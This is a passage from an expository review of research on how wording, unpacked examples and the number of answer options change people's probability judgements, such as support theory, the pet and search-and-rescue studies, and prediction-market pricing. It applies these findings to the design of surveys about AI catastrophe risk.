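The four outcomes divide up a single span of time, so a physician asked whether the farmer will live for more than ten years can hardly forget that he might live for five. But "not more than ten years" combines three of the outcomes, and physicians seem to have given them less probability together than they would have if they had considered each in turn. With only about 13 physicians per outcome, the total is imprecise, but its whole 95% confidence interval, 134% to 194%, is far above 100%. All four groups also gave figures higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

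The researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto, asking half for the probability that the farmer would survive his hospital stay and half for the probability that he would die during it. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. This fits the theory's prediction that people's probabilities for a claim and its opposite add up to 100%. The result is hard to explain if people simply overestimate whatever a question asks about, because the total should then have been higher. It is also evidence against the idea that respondents take the question as a hint, since a hint should have raised both answers. The physicians in Tel Aviv had even less reason to look for hints, because they knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes.

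In the last experiment, the wording affected what people would do for a patient. Another 148 students in Toronto read about a woman with lupus, an immune disease, who had a fever and a headache. One version of the case mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, while the other added four more alarming conditions, such as bleeding around the brain. Both stated that many diagnoses were possible. Of the students who saw only sinusitis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who saw the longer list. The suspicion that students took the wording as a hint is harder to dismiss here, because a student unsure of the medicine could reasonably read the named conditions as advice about what to rule out.

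### When the evidence favours every option

The physicians' total of 164% raises the question of how far such totals can rise. Koehler and his colleagues tackled it by measuring how much support possibilities lose when someone packs them together. Suppose that exactly one of four options, A, B, C and D, is true, and that a person judges each against "not that one". The support for "not A" is then some fraction w of what B, C and D would have separately:

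s(not A) = w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D))

Suppose there are four options, each with a support of 1. If w is 1, the other three options keep all their support when they are grouped as "not A", so each option gets 1/4 and the total is 100%. If w is 0.5, the support for "not A" is only 1.5, so each option gets 1/2.5, or 40%, and the total is 160%.

The researchers proposed that w shrinks as the option in question gains support:

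w = 1 − β × s(A)

β is a positive number that sets how fast the discount grows. Brenner and Koehler use an election as an example. Someone judging whether a popular incumbent will win may weigh reasons he could win against reasons he could lose, such as rumours of shady business dealings, without thinking about any particular challenger. Someone judging the weakest challenger's chances will more naturally consider each of her stronger rivals in turn. The alternatives therefore lose more support when the option under consideration is strong.

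An odd prediction follows. Evidence that makes every option look better should raise the probability of every option, even though they have only 100% to share. With an invented β of 0.1 and equal support for all four options, the figures are:

| Support for each option | w | Support for "not A" | Judged probability of each option | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 27% | 108% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 32% | 129% |
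| 5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 40% | 160% |

This is the enhancement effect. If w were constant, the total would be the same in every row.

To test the prediction, Koehler and colleagues asked 115 Stanford students and staff to guess what imaginary students were studying. Each imaginary student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and the only clue was one course the student had taken. Participants estimated the probability of each of the 16 combinations of four courses and four majors. The questions came in mixed order, with a different first name each time, to avoid prompting participants to make their answers for each course add up to 100%. The instructions did, however, point out that giving one major 35% meant giving the other three a combined 65%.

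A separate group of 46 students rated how closely each course related to each major, on a scale from 0 to 10. Statistics scored between 6.2 and 8.7 for the four majors, and Western Civilization between 5.8 and 7.3. French Literature and Modern Physics never scored above 3.5. Statistics suits all four majors fairly well, so taking it is poor evidence for any one of them over the others. A consistent judge might move probability from one major to another, but the total would stay at 100%.

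Only seven of the 115 participants had totals of 100% or less. The totals were also higher for Statistics and Western Civilization than for the two courses that suited none of the majors, as the theory predicted. New information can also raise the total. In another of their experiments, people read a murder story with five suspects, and the total probability of guilt across the suspects went up when people read more details that made all five look guiltier.

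News about AI could have a similar effect. A report of a far more capable system might make misuse, loss of control and several other routes to catastrophe all seem more plausible, and respondents who rate each route separately might raise every estimate. Some of that increase could be justified, because "no catastrophe" can become less likely, whereas the four majors covered every possibility, so their probabilities should always total 100%. But the enhancement effect would add to any justified increase, and the results of a survey that asked only about the separate routes would not show how much of the rise came from each.

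### People who plan searches for the missing

Most of these experiments compared groups of people who saw different wordings. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, instead questioned the same people twice about wilderness searches, where neglecting "everywhere else" can lead to deaths. Search planners mark out an area, divide it into segments, and estimate the probability that the lost person is in each segment or outside the area altogether, which they call the "rest of the world". According to Hill, the most common reason for failing to find someone in reasonable time is that the person has left the search area and the planners have been too slow to extend it.

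Hill recruited 32 men at a search-and-rescue conference. All had formal training in search planning, and on average they had helped to plan about 26 searches. Each man saw a map of a forest where a deer hunter had gone missing, with a search area of 29 square kilometres marked on it. He gave one probability that the hunter was inside the search area and another that the hunter was anywhere else in the world. Half of the men then judged five segments inside the search area one by one, while the other half judged five routes by which the hunter could have left it. All the men then gave the two overall probabilities again.

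| | Rest of the world, before | Rest of the world, after |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the five segments inside the area | 16% | 14% |
| Judged the five routes out of the area | 19% | 22% |

The difference between the groups was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.038). The changes were much smaller than those in the earlier experiments, perhaps because people are reluctant to abandon a number they have just given.

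Even so, a few percentage points could matter during a search. Suppose a team searches the whole area and doesn't find the hunter, though it would have had an 80% chance of finding him if he were there. A planner who began with a 14% probability for the rest of the world should now raise that to about 45%, and one who began with 22% should raise it to about 59%. Only the second planner should now think the hunter is more likely to be outside the search area than inside it.

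Learning may explain some of the change. Hill told all the men that there were only a few ways out, but just one group saw the five places marked on the map. A man who had underestimated how easy it was to leave the area would have been right to raise his estimate after seeing them.

Hill found no sign that experienced planners were less prone to the effect when he compared the men who had planned at least 15 searches with those who had planned 10 or fewer. But most of the men, experienced or not, did not show it. Only 11 of the 32 raised their estimate for the possibility they had just considered in detail, so the averages reflect changes by about a third of the group.

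Subadditivity was more widespread. Most of the men gave the five segments or the five routes a higher combined probability than they had first given the whole, but many of them did not then raise their estimate of the whole. If AI experts behave similarly, adding up separately rated risks will inflate a total more reliably than listing the same risks in a single question.

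## When does naming examples lower the estimate or leave it unchanged?

Under support theory, naming examples can raise an estimate or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, describe an earlier experiment that contradicted this: students gave "death from a natural cause" a higher probability than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". Tversky and Koehler had raised the estimate with a question of the same form, but theirs named heart disease and cancer, which are much more common causes of death. Psychologists call a drop caused by naming examples superadditivity. They also use the word when people judge a whole more probable than the sum of its separately judged parts.

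### Tarantulas and horses

The 2001 experiment tested whether the choice of example affects the estimate. The researchers gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States eight short questions. One was about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated the probability that she hates some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. Others estimated the probability that she hates a named pet "or some other types of pets". The named pet was either tarantulas, which are typical for a child to hate, or horses, which are atypical. Two more groups answered the question without a named pet, after spending a minute memorising a word list that included "tarantulas" or "horses".

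The researchers dropped one question because the students' own ratings of its examples contradicted the intended ones. The averages for the other seven were:

| | Typical example | Atypical example |
|---|---|---|
| Example named in the question | 57.3% | 44.6% |
| Example memorised beforehand | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| No example | 56.2% | 56.2% |

Naming an atypical example lowered the average estimate by nearly 12 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations, while naming a typical one made almost no difference. That is a large effect for a change of wording, though each group had only about 32 people. Every version described the same event, because each contrasted it with loving all pets.

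Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern with other materials, such as a businessman who deals with "England, France, or some other European country". Typical examples had no effect, and atypical ones lowered the estimate. According to Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, typical examples raised estimates for some loosely defined categories in the 2004 study, but a single item produced the rise. It asked about guns bought at a hardware store and gave a staple gun as the example. Anyone who had been thinking only of firearms would have been right to raise their estimate, because the example changed which event they were judging.

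Hadjichristidis and his co-authors point out that even Rottenstreich and Tversky, who supported support theory, predicted three times that naming examples would raise the estimate but observed it only twice. One of the two increases came from a question about whether a trial would end without a guilty verdict. The longer version mentioned a hung jury, so it may have reminded people of an outcome they would otherwise have overlooked.

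Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) found superadditivity on hard questions, where people see little evidence for any answer. Hadjichristidis and colleagues report that the probabilities people in this study gave to two options covering every possibility added up to less than 100%. Someone who knows nothing about two obscure rivers might, for example, give each a 40% chance of being the longer one. This contradicts support theory more fundamentally than the pet example does, because the theory's formula makes the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 100%. Questions about AI catastrophe are also hard, so researchers shouldn't assume that someone who gives catastrophe 10% would give "no catastrophe" 90%.

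Detail can also lower estimates when the examples are good. In six studies, Redden and Frederick found that unpacking often made an event seem less likely, especially when the details already came easily to mind. They attribute this to the effort of processing a longer description, because people treat that effort as a sign that the event is unlikely. A familiar example adds effort without reminding people of a possibility they had overlooked. *Support theory* doesn't include this effect of effort, so one way to test the explanation is to make the same list harder to read, which should lower the estimate.

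The number of reasons people imagine may also matter. *Making probability judgments of future product failures* (2012) reports that consumers who imagined reasons a product might fail judged failure more probable than consumers who imagined none. But as they imagined more reasons, their estimates rose and then fell.

### Reading a category through its typical members

Sloman, Hadjichristidis and their co-authors think that people interpret categories narrowly. A student asked about pets that a child might hate thinks of tarantulas and snakes and judges the whole category by them, so naming tarantulas doesn't change her estimate. Naming horses lowers it, because she then considers a case she would have ignored and sees little reason to think a child would hate horses.

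This doesn't yet explain a drop, since adding a weak case to strong ones should still increase the total. The researchers suggest several possible changes to support theory. In one, people average the support for the examples instead of adding it up. Suppose tarantulas and the other pets she has in mind have a support of 6, horses have 1, and "loves all pets" has 5. Her answer to the plain question is 6/11, or 55%. If she averages horses with the rest, the support falls to 3.5 and her answer to 3.5/8.5, or 41%. Naming tarantulas leaves the average at 6 and her answer at 55%.

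Averaging can even lead people to see less support for a broader possibility than for one of its parts. Hadjichristidis and his colleagues cite an experiment with a description of Linda, an outspoken, socially conscious single woman. People saw more support for "Linda is a journalist" than for "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", although the second must be at least as probable. The effect disappeared when the question was about a large class, such as randomly selected Americans. People may average support when they judge resemblance to a description and add it when they judge frequencies.

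Narrow reading, unlike support theory, predicts that an atypical example will lower the estimate only if it is part of the question. The results for memorised words fit this prediction, since "horses" had no effect when students had only studied it. If the same holds for AI, an improbable scenario in a survey's introduction should lower the estimate less than one in the question itself.

### Searching a limited memory

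Other psychologists start from what people can recall. Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, tested a model called HyGene. In this model, the facts of a case bring possible explanations to mind, but working memory can hold only a few of them at a time. The person then compares the explanation in question with those few. If some of its rivals are missing, it will look too probable, so when people judge several explanations separately, the total of their estimates will be too high.

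HyGene predicts that distracted people will be more subadditive because they compare fewer alternatives. Support theory makes no such prediction, since it doesn't specify how memory produces support. Sprenger and colleagues found this increase in two experiments that divided people's attention while they made their judgements. In a third, they divided attention during the learning stage, and people's later estimates rose, which HyGene had not predicted.

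Memory limits could also explain a drop in the estimate if a named example displaces a stronger one. Suppose someone can keep only three scenarios in mind, with supports of 4, 3 and 3, and the alternative has a support of 10. Her estimate is 50%. If a named scenario with a support of 1 displaces one of the 3s, the total falls to 8 and her estimate falls to 44%. If this explanation is right, people should recall fewer of the strong scenarios after reading a weak one.

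Dasgupta and colleagues object that memory models like HyGene, in their current form, can only predict that naming an example raises the estimate, so displacement would have to be added to them. The memorised word "horses" is also evidence against displacement, because it should have crowded out tarantulas just as a named example would, unless the students had stopped thinking about the list by the time they answered.

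### Starting from the named example

Dasgupta and her co-authors propose that people generate possibilities one after another, each prompted by the last, as well as retrieving them from memory. They model this process with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method statisticians use to estimate probabilities when there are too many possibilities to check.

In a simplified example, a doctor considers three explanations for a patient's symptoms: stomach flu, stomach cancer and a chest infection, with plausibilities in the ratio 6 to 1 to 3. The correct probability of a stomach illness is therefore 7/10. She starts from one explanation and, at each step, picks one of the other two at random. If it is more plausible, she moves to it. If it is less plausible, she moves with a probability equal to its plausibility divided by that of her current explanation, and otherwise stays. Her estimate is the share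 of steps she spends on stomach illnesses.

From stomach flu, she considers the chest infection half the time and moves to it on half of those occasions, so she has a 25% chance of leaving stomach illnesses. From stomach cancer, both alternatives are more plausible, so she always moves, and half the time she moves to the chest infection. If nobody has named an illness, suppose that she starts from stomach flu six times out of seven and from stomach cancer otherwise. Counting her starting point and one further step, the average estimates are:

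| Illness named in the question | Chance that the next step is a stomach illness | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stomach flu | 75% | 88% |
| None | 71% | 86% |
| Stomach cancer | 50% | 75% |

With more steps, all three estimates approach 70%. The typical example raises the estimate by only two points because she would probably have started there anyway, while the atypical one lowers it by 11. With these numbers, at least, a small experiment would detect the drop and miss the rise.

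The model predicts that examples will have less effect on people who have more time to think, and that the same example can raise or lower an estimate depending on the evidence. To test the model, the researchers asked people to imagine a scene containing a pillow, for instance, and to estimate the probability that it also contained an object beginning with A. Some questions named typical objects, such as an armchair, and others named atypical ones, such as an airplane. The initial letter determined which objects counted, so the examples could not add any.

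In the first experiment, 59 people had 20 seconds for each question. Typical examples raised their estimates and atypical examples lowered them, each by about 0.6 standard deviations of the within-person differences. The second experiment, with 180 people, paired each set of examples with two scenes, so that a coffee maker was typical beside a sink and atypical beside a road. Atypical examples again lowered estimates, but typical ones did not raise them.

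The evidence on time and attention is mixed. When 62 people had only five seconds per question, typical examples raised their estimates more, but atypical ones did not clearly lower them more. When 69 people had to remember three digits while answering, atypical examples lowered estimates more, but typical ones did not raise them more. Typical examples may raise estimates mainly when people are hurried or would struggle to think of cases themselves, as with objects beginning with A. Neither condition applies to an expert who has thought about AI risk for years and can take as long as she likes to answer.

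### Noise

Subadditivity can also arise without forgetting or misreading. In the theory of Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases, but sometimes misread a case. If d is the chance of misreading any one case and P is the correct probability, the average estimate is:

P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d = (1 − 2d) × P + d

Suppose d is 5% and an event has a probability of 10%. The average estimate is then 14%. If people judge two equal halves of the event separately, the average estimate for each half is 9.5%, for a total of 19%. Four equal quarters would total 29%. Each extra part adds d to the total, whatever the part is. For a claim and its opposite, the errors cancel out and the two average estimates add up to 100%.

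The Bayesian Sampler leads to a similar result. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) lists it and the noise theory as the two leading explanations of human bias in probability judgements. In this model, people take a small number of mental samples, N, and combine them with a prior guess of weight α. According to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, the estimates for M parts then add up to more than the estimate for the whole by (M − 1) × α / (N + 2α), so more samples mean less subadditivity.

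Unlike support theory, the noise theory predicts that only the number of parts matters, whatever evidence people see for each one. Koehler and colleagues' experiment on students' majors contradicts the simple version of the noise theory. Participants always judged four majors, so their totals should have been the same for every course, but the totals were higher for Statistics than for French Literature.

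The Tel Aviv physicians' estimates are also hard to reconcile with this prediction. The four outcomes covered every possibility, so the estimates should total 100% + 2d. They totaled 164%, which requires a d of 32%. No average estimate could then be below 32%, yet the physicians' average estimate of the patient's chance of dying in hospital was 14%. Even the bottom of the confidence interval for the total, 134%, requires a d of 17%, which is still above 14%.

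Noise may still be part of the explanation. In *Dissecting Bayes*, people saw a sample of 5 or 30 points from a distribution and then estimated probabilities for regions of it. Their estimates for two regions added up to more than their estimate for the two combined. The paper calls this super-additive, while support theory usually calls it subadditive. Forgotten scenarios and atypical examples cannot explain this excess. The result is a reason to expect inflated totals from separate questions about AI risks, even if the respondents know every scenario well.

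### Replications

The effect of a longer list on the residual category has replicated more consistently than the effect of naming examples in a single question. *Medicine in words and numbers* compared short and long lists of diagnoses for three patients, with about 85 respondents. In all three cases, "other" received less probability on the short list than the diagnoses it covered received together on the long one, whichever response scale people used.

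Preregistered studies, in which researchers publish their plans before collecting data, have mostly tested related effects. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated experiments on how dividing possibilities into options affects estimates. No preregistered study seems to have repeated the basic comparison between a packed and an unpacked question.

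Dividing a risk among its possible causes can also make it seem less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor (2023) told some people that everyone had a 58% chance of a flea-borne infection, and told others how that risk was divided among seven kinds of flea. The second group judged infection less likely. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, confirmed this with 192 people, but found that a minority caused it. Most people who saw the seven figures answered close to 58%, while a few gave very low answers, sometimes because they had averaged the figures instead of adding them. Those who mentioned the 58% when explaining their answers showed no effect.

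Helping people with the arithmetic reduced the difference. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* reports a difference of 0.70 standard deviations in a baseline experiment, 0.23 with a pie chart, and none after a preliminary maths problem. These participants were given the probabilities, whereas respondents to an AI survey usually have to supply their own. But a survey that showed published estimates for each route to catastrophe could produce the same error, and readers could not tell from the average that only a few respondents had made it.

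### Robot armies and pandemics

Suppose a survey defines an AI catastrophe as more than a million deaths caused by AI. One random group gets that definition alone. For a second group, the question adds "through a takeover by robot armies or in any other way", and for a third, "through an AI-assisted pandemic or in any other way". The event is the same for all three. The explanations lead to different predictions, none of which comes from an actual AI survey:

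| Explanation | Naming robot armies | Naming an AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Support theory | Same or higher | Same or higher |
| Narrow reading, with averaging | Lower | Same, or higher if it seems stronger than the usual scenarios |
| Limited memory, with displacement | Lower | Higher if people had overlooked it |
| Sampling from a starting point | Lower | Higher, mainly for hurried respondents |
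| Effort of reading more detail | Lower | Lower if the scenario is already familiar |
| Noise alone | Same | Same |

Most likely, naming robot armies will lower the estimate and naming a pandemic will raise it. The first prediction has better support, because atypical examples lowered estimates in several experiments, while typical ones often had no effect. If naming robot armies does lower the estimate, that would contradict support theory but would not show which of the other explanations is right.

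Both predictions assume that respondents find robot armies far-fetched and a pandemic plausible. An unusual example can also raise an estimate. In *Unpacking estimates of task duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014) found that people expected a job to take longer when its description named an atypical but lengthy component. Similarly, an engineered virus may not be the first thing respondents think of when they read "AI catastrophe", but naming it could still raise their estimate if they find it convincing.

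Specialists and the public may also respond differently to the same example. A machine-learning researcher who thinks mostly about misuse or loss of control may find robot armies absurd and lower her estimate. Someone who knows the subject mainly from films may see robot armies as the typical case, so naming them might leave the estimate unchanged or even raise it. In a survey of both groups, these changes could cancel out, so an unchanged average would not show that the wording had no effect.

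## Does the number of answer options itself move the answers?

The number of options can change people's estimates whatever the options are, so this effect is separate from that of naming a particular scenario, such as robot armies, which depends on what respondents think about it. Psychologists use the term partition dependence for the way judged probabilities shift towards an equal share for each option offered, which is 1/2 with two options and 1/5 with five. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start from these equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know.

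Someone who knows nothing about the options can reasonably start by giving each an equal probability. If ten strangers enter a competition, an outsider has no reason to give any of them more than a 1/10 chance of winning. But people can usually divide the same possibilities in several ways. Someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather in a distant city might give snow a probability of 1/2 if the options are "snow" and "no snow", but 1/3 if they are "snow", "rain" and "dry".

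Support theory also predicts that splitting an option will raise the probability people give it, but only because naming the parts adds support. In partition dependence, the second option gets its own share of the probability, even if the respondent already had both parts in mind. Either account could explain the 30% increase when researchers split a branch of the fault tree in two. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to change the number of possibilities people count without giving them more to read or remember.

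### Sunday and the other six days

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) varied the number of possibilities a question suggested without listing them. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Neither wording lists the days, and people already know what they are. If anything, the first wording draws more attention to the other days, so support theory gives no obvious reason for it to produce higher answers.

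The wording that suggested two possibilities did produce higher answers, according to Ding and Feldman's account of the original studies, four of which they later repeated. In the first study, 94 people answered the question about Sunday and two similar ones, about a women's lacrosse title and about which of 30 large companies' shares would rise most. When the wording suggested many possibilities, 49% of the answers matched an equal share among them, compared with 19% when the wording suggested two.

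To check whether the "hottest day" wording simply lowers people's answers, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people how likely the hottest day was to fall on a weekday. If people give equal shares to the possibilities each wording suggests, the "hottest day" wording should now produce the higher answers, at 5/7 (71%) compared with 1/2. The averages were 72% with that wording and 61% with the other.

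They also tested people who had some relevant information. In one study, 73 people read excerpts from a recommendation letter for a job applicant, whose prospective employer planned to hire 10 of 100 applicants. The median probability that she would get an offer was 40% with the two-possibility wording and 23% with the other wording. This result is harder to interpret because the figure of 10 in 100 is relevant to her chances, so people who moved towards it may just have been reasoning better.

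Ding and Feldman put all these questions to 603 Americans online, with a different lacrosse team and company. The average answers were:

| Event | Equal share when the wording suggests many possibilities | Average, two-possibility wording | Average, many-possibility wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 14% | 32% | 27% |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse title | 14% | 28% | 25% |
| IBM's shares rise most | 3% | 20% | 18% |
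| The hottest day is a weekday | 71% | 57% | 67% |
| The applicant gets an offer | 10% | 60% | 48% |

All five differences are in the predicted direction, but most are smaller than in 2003. The IBM difference could easily be due to chance, and the lacrosse difference was statistically significant on only one of two tests. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records it as mixed. The effect seems to be real, but on questions like these it is only a few points, or about ten at most.

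One result failed to replicate at all. In the 2003 study, 144 people chose between $10 for certain and $50 if General Motors had the best-performing of the 30 shares. With the two-possibility wording, 23% took the gamble, and 11% did with the other wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. The original participants could win real money and the later ones could not, but it is hard to see why hypothetical money would make people less sensitive to wording.

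### Weighing the options against the evidence

Fox and Rottenstreich, and later See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2006), extended support theory to include the number of options. In odds form, the model is:

odds = (options for / options against)^(1−λ) × (evidence odds)^λ

The evidence odds are the odds a person would give if the number of options had no effect on her. The weight she puts on the evidence is λ (lambda). Her answer depends only on the evidence if λ is 1, and she gives every option an equal share if λ is 0.

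Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, reaches nearly the same formula from a different starting point. He assumes that people want to report something close to their real beliefs but also want to stay noncommittal, which pulls their answers towards an even spread. In his model, people raise their belief in each option to the power λ and then scale the results to add up to 1. Suppose someone's total belief in a catastrophe is p, and the survey splits it into *a* equally likely options. Together those options have a weight of:

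a × (p/a)^λ = a^(1−λ) × p^λ

If the *b* options without a catastrophe are also equally likely, their combined weight is b^(1−λ) × (1 − p)^λ. Dividing the first weight by this one gives the formula above.

The two models give different predictions when the respondent finds some options more plausible than others. In the option-count formula, an option she finds absurd still counts as a full option. In Suleymanov's model, it adds almost nothing because her belief in it is already close to zero. A survey could test which model is right by adding "robot armies" as a separate answer.

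Suppose a respondent's evidence favours "no AI catastrophe" by 19 to 1, which is a probability of 5%, and her λ is 0.8. If the survey offers "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the options cancel out:

(1/1)^0.2 × (1/19)^0.8 = 0.095, or a probability of 8.7%

If catastrophe is one of five options, the first term becomes (1/4)^0.2 and her answer falls to 6.7%. If three of the five options are kinds of catastrophe, the term becomes (3/2)^0.2 and her three answers add up to 9.3%. Her evidence is the same throughout. With other values of λ, the figures are:

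| λ | One option of two | One option of five | Three options of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 8.7% | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| 0.5 | 18.7% | 10.3% | 21.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 60% |

Whenever λ is below 1, every layout in the table gives a figure above 5%. The formula gives exactly 5% only if catastrophe is one of 20 options, because its equal share then matches her evidence. A yes-or-no question pulls small probabilities upwards more strongly than a list of five options with a single catastrophe, even though it may look neutral.

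### How far to trust the formula

Suleymanov fitted his model to an experiment by Benjamin and colleagues (2017), who asked people how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. The coin is a better test than the weather because the correct probabilities are known. The best-fitting λ was about 0.69 for 308 Berkeley students and about 0.23 for 104 customers at a Pittsburgh food court, who came much closer to giving every option the same share.

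A single λ did not fit all the layouts. With three options (four heads or fewer, exactly five, and six or more), the correct probabilities are about 38%, 25% and 38%. The students' averages were within about half a percentage point of a third each, which implies a λ close to 0. When the researchers split the outcomes into five options, students from the same population gave answers that were less even than the correct ones, with a λ of 2.17. Suleymanov suggests that people's confidence in their own beliefs varies with the events they have to judge. Nobody can measure λ on one question and use it to correct the answers to another, so the 0.8 in the AI example is only an illustration.

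Even the form of the formula is open to dispute. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes that people take a weighted average of the evidence and the equal share. With a weight of 90% on the evidence, the respondent who believes 5% would answer 9.5% when catastrophe is one option of two and 6.5% when it is one of five, close to the first model's figures. But if someone's evidence supports only 0.1%, the first model with a λ of 0.8 gives 0.4% on a yes-or-no question, while the weighted average gives 5.1%. Since some people give AI catastrophe far less than 5%, a fixed weight of 90% can't be right for them. The two models give similar estimates at moderate probabilities but differ more than tenfold at the very low ones that matter most in arguments about extinction.

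Fox and Clemen argue that forgetting, ambiguous categories and a wish to please the researcher cannot fully account for partition dependence, but a tendency to give each option an equal share does not seem to fully account for the fault-tree results either. The causes that the battery tree left under "all other problems" had four branches on the full tree. According to the option-count formula, turning one option into four can multiply the odds by four at most, and only if people ignore everything they know. Among the students, the odds of those causes rose from 14:86 on the battery tree to 46.8:53.2 on the full tree, a factor of 5.4. The students were also using what they knew about cars, because their answers on the full tree were far from equal. Presumably, some of those who saw the battery tree had also forgotten the missing causes.

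The factor for the mechanics was 2.9, which the formula can produce with a λ of 0.24. That is a very low weight for people with 15 years' experience to put on their own knowledge, so equal shares probably don't fully explain their answers either.

### What knowledge does

In two of Fox and Clemen's five studies, the bias towards giving each option an equal probability was weaker among people who knew more about the subject. In another, leading experts in decision analysis, whose work involves eliciting probabilities from others, also showed this bias. These findings are compatible because someone can be an expert in eliciting probabilities while knowing very little about the event in question.

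See and her co-authors controlled what participants knew by showing them a series of objects, such as coloured shapes, that appeared with different frequencies. Participants then judged how likely each feature was. Their answers fell between the frequency they had seen and an equal share for each value the feature could take. With two colours and four shapes, for example, answers would be pulled towards 1/2 for a colour and 1/4 for a shape, even if participants had seen that colour and that shape equally often. The pull was generally weaker among participants who felt more confident about what they had learned.

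*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* treats this as sensible. In its model, a person with no reason to favour any option starts by giving them all equal probability, and this starting guess has less influence as she draws more mental samples. Suppose she starts with one imaginary case per option, and 5% of the cases she then samples are catastrophes. After 20 samples, her estimate is 9.1% if there are two options and 8.0% if there are five. After 200, it is about 5.4% either way.

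AI researchers are hard to place on this scale because they know their systems but have no actual catastrophes to draw on. Confidence might make the options influence their answers less without making those answers more accurate, since a researcher who is sure of a badly mistaken figure will also give that figure on every questionnaire.

Asking for a range instead of a single number does not remove this effect. In two studies reported in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people gave a lower and an upper probability, and their answers still depended on the number of possibilities. This is a little surprising, because a respondent who knows nothing could have answered "between 0 and 100%" regardless of the number of options.

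One reason may be that many people work out probabilities by counting. Fox and Levav, in *Partition–Edit–Count*, found that people typically divide the possibilities into interchangeable cases, strike out those that new information excludes, count what remains and report the ratio. This gives the right answer for dice but the wrong one in the Monty Hall problem, where a game-show host who knows which of three doors hides a prize opens an empty one that the contestant has not chosen. Most people count two closed doors and give each a 1/2 chance, but the one the contestant did not choose has a 2/3 chance of hiding the prize.

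### Traders with money at stake

Survey respondents lose no money by answering carelessly, but a market trader who overprices an outcome should lose money to one who doesn't, so competition might remove the effect. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) looked for the effect in four datasets from betting and prediction markets, where people trade tickets that pay out if an event happens and a ticket's price serves as a probability.

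The first came from a laboratory experiment with 192 traders. According to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, the researchers divided the possible values of a quantity, such as the temperature in Münster, into four intervals. They merged the two lowest intervals into a single ticket in one group's market, and the two highest in the other group's. Each group therefore traded three tickets, but temperatures above 20°C had two tickets in the first market and one in the second.

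When temperatures of 20°C or more were split between two tickets, the one for 20 to 23.9°C traded at 0.354 and the one for 24°C or more at 0.496, for a total of 0.85. A single ticket covering both ranges traded at 0.707. Across all the events, the average gap between the split and single prices was 0.267 for financial questions, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for weather. If traders had ignored the evidence and priced all three tickets equally, the gap would have been 0.333, because two tickets would total 0.667 and one would be worth 0.333. The gap on financial questions was 80% of the gap that equal pricing would produce.

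Competition could have provided a harder test. Each group traded only its own tickets, so nobody could buy the single ticket cheaply in one market and sell the two parts at a profit in the other. Prices could improve only if enough traders in the same market judged the probabilities more accurately.

In the second experiment, 456 people traded for several weeks on basketball and World Cup results. The probabilities they stated for a range typically totalled 0.20 more for basketball and 0.15 more for football when the range was split into parts. More time and a familiar subject did not remove the effect.

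The other two data sets came from existing markets. Prices in 153 markets on economic statistics predicted the figures adequately but leaned towards equal probabilities for all the outcomes. Well-informed traders at major financial institutions took part in these markets, according to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*. In nine years of horse-racing data, bettors overrated long shots more when there were fewer horses, as expected if they start from equal probabilities, such as 1/5 in a field of five and 1/12 in a field of twelve. Races with few runners may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments. Sonnemann and his colleagues acknowledge that a specialised theory might explain any one of their four results, but argue that no alternative explains them all.

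### Options as a hint from the authors

A respondent might reasonably take the options as a hint, as she might with a named example. If three of the five options describe catastrophes, she may conclude that the people who wrote the question take catastrophe seriously and think its different forms are worth distinguishing. If she knows less than they do, raising her own estimate somewhat is as reasonable as listening to any other expert.

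This explanation fits some of the evidence poorly. Readers can't infer from either wording about Sunday what its author expects from the weather. When few horses are entered in a race, their owners aren't signalling anything to bettors about the slowest one's chances. The coin experiment is less clear-cut, because a student who could not calculate the probabilities might have assumed that the researchers had chosen three options that were about equally likely.

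The most direct test is to show people that the options are arbitrary. In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, Xing and colleagues (2020) asked members of a college community, many of whom received financial aid, to divide aid money among income brackets. The amount they gave to households earning $75,000 or less changed dramatically depending on how the researchers drew the brackets. Williams and colleagues (2020) report that strong effects remained in a further version that made the arbitrariness plain by showing participants both sets of brackets. But these participants were dividing money, and people may want to give every bracket something out of fairness, a motive that doesn't apply to judging probabilities.

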